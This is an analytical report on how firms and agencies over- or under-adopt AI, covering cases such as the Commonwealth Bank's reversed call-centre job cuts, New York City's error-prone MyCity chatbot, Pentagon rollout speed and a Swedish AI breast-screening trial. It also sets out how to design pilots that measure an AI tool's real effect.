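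Some firms that cut jobs have since reversed course. In June 2026, Ford said it had hired or promoted 350 veteran engineers because AI quality-control tools had not worked as well as expected (Bussewitz, 2026, *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts…*). Ford still credits AI with part of its quality gains, so it seems to have corrected an over-adoption without moving to under-adoption.

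Nobody knows how common such reversals are, partly because companies don't always announce them. HCAMag cites research by the firm Careerminds in which about two-thirds of employers had rehired for at least a quarter of the roles they had cut. The research and advisory company Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2027 half of the companies that attributed staff cuts to AI will rehire people for similar work under different job titles, which would make the prediction hard to check.

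Job cuts may also reduce how much firms benefit from AI that works. Researchers writing in Fortune analysed millions of employee reviews along with company accounts and hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs. They argue that layoffs turn employees against AI, and that employees' attitude to AI is one of the best predictors of how productive a firm becomes with it. Struggling firms may have both layoffs and unhappy staff, so the layoffs may not be the cause of the hostility to AI. But people who fear for their jobs have a reason not to tell managers which of their tasks AI could do.

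### The Commonwealth Bank's 45 jobs

One of the best-documented reversals took place at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia in 2025. In late July the bank announced it would cut 45 customer service jobs after introducing a voice bot to sort incoming calls. It said the bot had reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to ITPro.

But according to the Finance Sector Union's *WIN*, calls were increasing, and managers were offering overtime and telling team leaders to answer phones. The union took the bank to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal. *CBA to keep roles it had reviewed after installing AI bot* (Crozier, 2025) reported on August 21 that the bank would keep the jobs after a three-week review. The bank told Information Age that it had made an error and should have been more thorough, and it apologised to the employees. The union says managers admitted they had not properly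 considered that the rise in calls would last for months.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. For 2,000 calls a week to occupy 45 people working 38 hours each, the average call would have to last about 51 minutes. Calls simple enough for a bot to handle are presumably much shorter. At ten minutes each, 2,000 calls amount to about nine full-time jobs. The bank may have had other reasons for choosing the number 45, but the reported saving in calls is far too small to justify it.

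The bank and the union could both have been right about the calls. If calls would have risen by 3,000 a week without the bot and rose by 1,000 with it, the bot saved staff 2,000 calls a week, but they were still busier than before. The mistake would then have been more about how much work would remain than about what the bot could do.

### AI as an excuse

The union says instead that the bank used AI as cover for cutting costs. According to Information Age, it emerged earlier in 2025 that the bank was hiring more than 100 software engineers in India to replace Australian workers it had dismissed. An executive who uses AI as an excuse for cutting costs may still have an accurate belief about what it can do.

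US employers increasingly name AI as a reason for job cuts. CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026) gives figures from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that tracks job-cut announcements. From January to November 2026, employers attributed 142,393 cuts to AI, which was 21% of the total and 160% more than a year earlier. Blumenfeld's *Challenger Report* (2026) shows that total cuts fell by 41% over the same period. That fall is weak evidence about AI, because more than half of it came from government, where cuts had been extremely high in 2025.

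Employers have been less willing to blame AI on official forms. Since March 2025 New York State has asked companies that file mass-layoff notices to tick a box if "technological innovation or automation" contributed. Over 160 companies filed notices in the first year or so, and none ticked it, according to the National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026). Challenger's figures imply that AI accounted for about 5% of announced cuts nationally in 2025. At that rate, about eight of these companies would have ticked the box, but a few very large layoffs elsewhere could account for much of the national figure. The companies may also have thought the question was optional, or that it applied only if AI was the sole cause.

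The management professor Peter Cappelli says in CFO Brew's *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear* that some announcements of AI-related layoffs are spin, because investors like to hear them. Zhao, another expert quoted there, thinks many firms are moving money to parts of the business where they plan to use more AI. In that case AI hasn't replaced the dismissed workers, but the firm is still betting on AI's capability.

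In *AI isn't paying off in the way companies think*, Angelo (2026) reports on a Gartner survey in which 80% of companies had reduced their workforce, but the reductions did not correlate with higher returns. The firms may have cut jobs before their tools worked, or for reasons unrelated to the tools.

Excuses and reallocation probably explain a large share of the job cuts that companies attribute to AI, so the Challenger total is a poor measure of misjudged capability. They explain Ford's case less well, because Ford had deployed its tools and publicly admitted that they fell short.

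### New York City's chatbot

When a public agency relies too much on AI, the people harmed are often outside the agency. In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Officials described it as a source of trusted information drawn from more than 2,000 city web pages.

In March 2024, reporters at the news site The Markup asked New York City's MyCity chatbot ordinary questions about the law and found that it sometimes told people to break the law. For example, it said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and landlords could refuse tenants who paid with housing vouchers. Both are illegal in the city.

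Officials seem to have assumed that a model with access to the right pages would give the right answers. Business owners would have had trouble spotting the wrong answers, which sounded as confident as the correct ones. Outsiders revealed the errors five months after the launch. Mayor Eric Adams defended the chatbot as a pilot whose faults the city would fix, and kept it online. The city's lawyers could have found the errors before the launch by asking a few dozen questions whose answers they already knew. Today's models would probably make fewer such mistakes, but an agency would still need to run the same check to know.

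### Over-reliance and speed in the armed forces

Knowing a little about AI may be worse than knowing nothing. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, some of them with advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least knowledge and experience of AI were slightly reluctant to rely on it. Those with a little more tended to trust it too much, which levelled off among the most knowledgeable.

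The participants were members of the public, not soldiers. Horowitz and Kahn also measured people's knowledge of AI rather than assigning it at random, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern. If the pattern holds for officers, a one-day course on AI could turn sceptics into people who trust AI too readily.

In its AI strategy of January 2026, the US defence department tells the armed forces to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfectly aligned AI. The department also aims to give them access to the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

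Shanahan and Reiner partly agree in their foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues. They cite the Pentagon strategist Andy Marshall, who argued that the most dangerous error is to misjudge how well one's own institution can adapt. They think a side that treats reorganisation as optional responds slowly to AI threats.

But they also note that the Pentagon's early military AI failed where data were poor, testing was inadequate and the stakes were highest. They warn that deploying AI faster without independent testing means discovering its failures after deployment. Keeping AI out of launch decisions does not remove the danger from nuclear command either, because the armed forces are adding AI to the sensors and warning systems that inform those decisions, so a commander with full control of the weapons could still act on a false alarm.

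Some arithmetic shows what a 30-day target leaves room for. If a system completes $n$ independent, realistic trials without a failure, its true failure rate is below about

$$\frac{3}{n}$$

with 95% confidence. Showing that it fails less than once in 1,000 uses therefore takes about 3,000 trials without a single failure. A team can run that many automated tests of a document-search tool in a month, but not 3,000 field exercises with troops. The strategy's ranking of risks is reasonable for searching documents, where a person can correct a mistake cheaply, and much harder to defend for choosing targets.

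### The cost of holding back

Under-adoption is harder to document because it produces no failure for anyone to report. For example, a hospital that doesn't use an AI tool isn't held responsible for the cancers the tool would have found.

A Swedish breast screening trial called MASAI shows what can be lost when an organisation holds back AI. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their scans read by radiologists in the usual way or with support from AI. Hernström and colleagues (2025) report that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and required 44% fewer readings. At those rates, a programme that screens 100,000 women without AI would miss about 140 cancers that AI-supported screening would have found. Some of those might never have caused harm, and doctors would have found others later. The trial tested a specialised system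 rather than a frontier model, but firms and agencies face the same kind of decision about frontier models.

Buying an AI tool doesn't guarantee that people will benefit from it. Dreyfuss and Raux cite an experiment in which radiologists received high-quality AI predictions, but their diagnoses became no more accurate because they gave the predictions the wrong weight. In the Swedish trial, the AI's risk score helped determine how many radiologists read each scan, so the gain depended less on how much each doctor trusted it.

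Firms can also expect too little of AI in customer service, where the Commonwealth Bank expected too much. *AI Is Changing Work More Slowly Than Leaders Expected* (Tsipursky, 2026) cites a study in which an AI assistant made customer-support workers 15% more productive on average, with the largest gains for the least experienced. The Commonwealth Bank had about 2,400 contact-centre staff, so the same gain there would be worth about 360 extra workers, eight times the 45 jobs it tried to cut. The result may not carry over to a bank, but a manager who concluded from the voice bot's failure that AI was useless in call centres could be giving up far more than the bot was expected to save.

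### What a pilot can show

An executive's impression of AI usually comes from a handful of tasks, with nothing to compare them to. A good pilot gives similar work to a group with AI and a group without it, preferably chosen at random. If calls in the group with AI go from $A_0$ to $A_1$ and calls in the other group go from $B_0$ to $B_1$, the estimated effect of AI is

$$(A_1 - A_0) - (B_1 - B_0)$$

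Here is an invented example for a voice bot:

| Weekly calls reaching staff | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offices with the bot | 10,000 | 10,600 | +600 |
| Offices without the bot | 10,000 | 11,000 | +1,000 |

The bot reduced calls by 400 a week compared with what would have happened without it. A manager who saw only the first row would think the bot had failed, while one who saw only a report that it had saved 400 calls might cut jobs in offices that had become busier.

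The pilot also has to be large enough to detect a difference between the tool and staff. If the tool gets 80% of cases right and staff get 70% right, the pilot needs about 290 cases in each group for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the tool gets 90% right and staff get 60%, it needs about 30 in each group. A few dozen cases per group can therefore show that a tool is much better or much worse than staff, but can't reliably show which is better when the difference is small.

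Measurement matters even when the users are experts, since the developers in METR's early trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down. It is also the only way for a firm to find out how well AI does the firm's own work. Epoch AI graded models on its staff's regular tasks and found that none met its standard for an employee, which it would not have learned from the models' benchmark scores.

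**Staged rollout** extends the comparison. The firm in the customer-support study introduced its assistant gradually, so researchers could compare workers who had it with those who were still waiting. A firm can also keep a small share of the work with people after the rollout so that managers can continue the comparison. Blumenfeld reports that Procter & Gamble plans to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, which gives it time to automate in stages. If automation disappoints in the first factories, the company can revise the plan before extending it to the rest.

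Pilots can make AI look better than it is, because enthusiasts often volunteer for them and the staff whom the tool might replace are still there to make up for its failures. Betsy Summers, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Bussewitz that companies overlook work outside formal job descriptions, such as building trust within a team. Much of that work continues during a pilot and stops only when the people leave. A firm can test how the tool performs without them by moving some of the staff to other duties for a few months before it dismisses anyone. If the tool fails, those staff can return to their old work. By contrast, former employees who consider coming back are asking for more money, Bussewitz reports.

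A firm that rejects an AI tool needs to test it again later, because its staff won't see the tool improve while they aren't using it. A firm that turned down a model in January has learned little about the models on sale in December. If it keeps its test cases and its staff's grades, it can repeat the comparison on each new model for much less than the first pilot cost.
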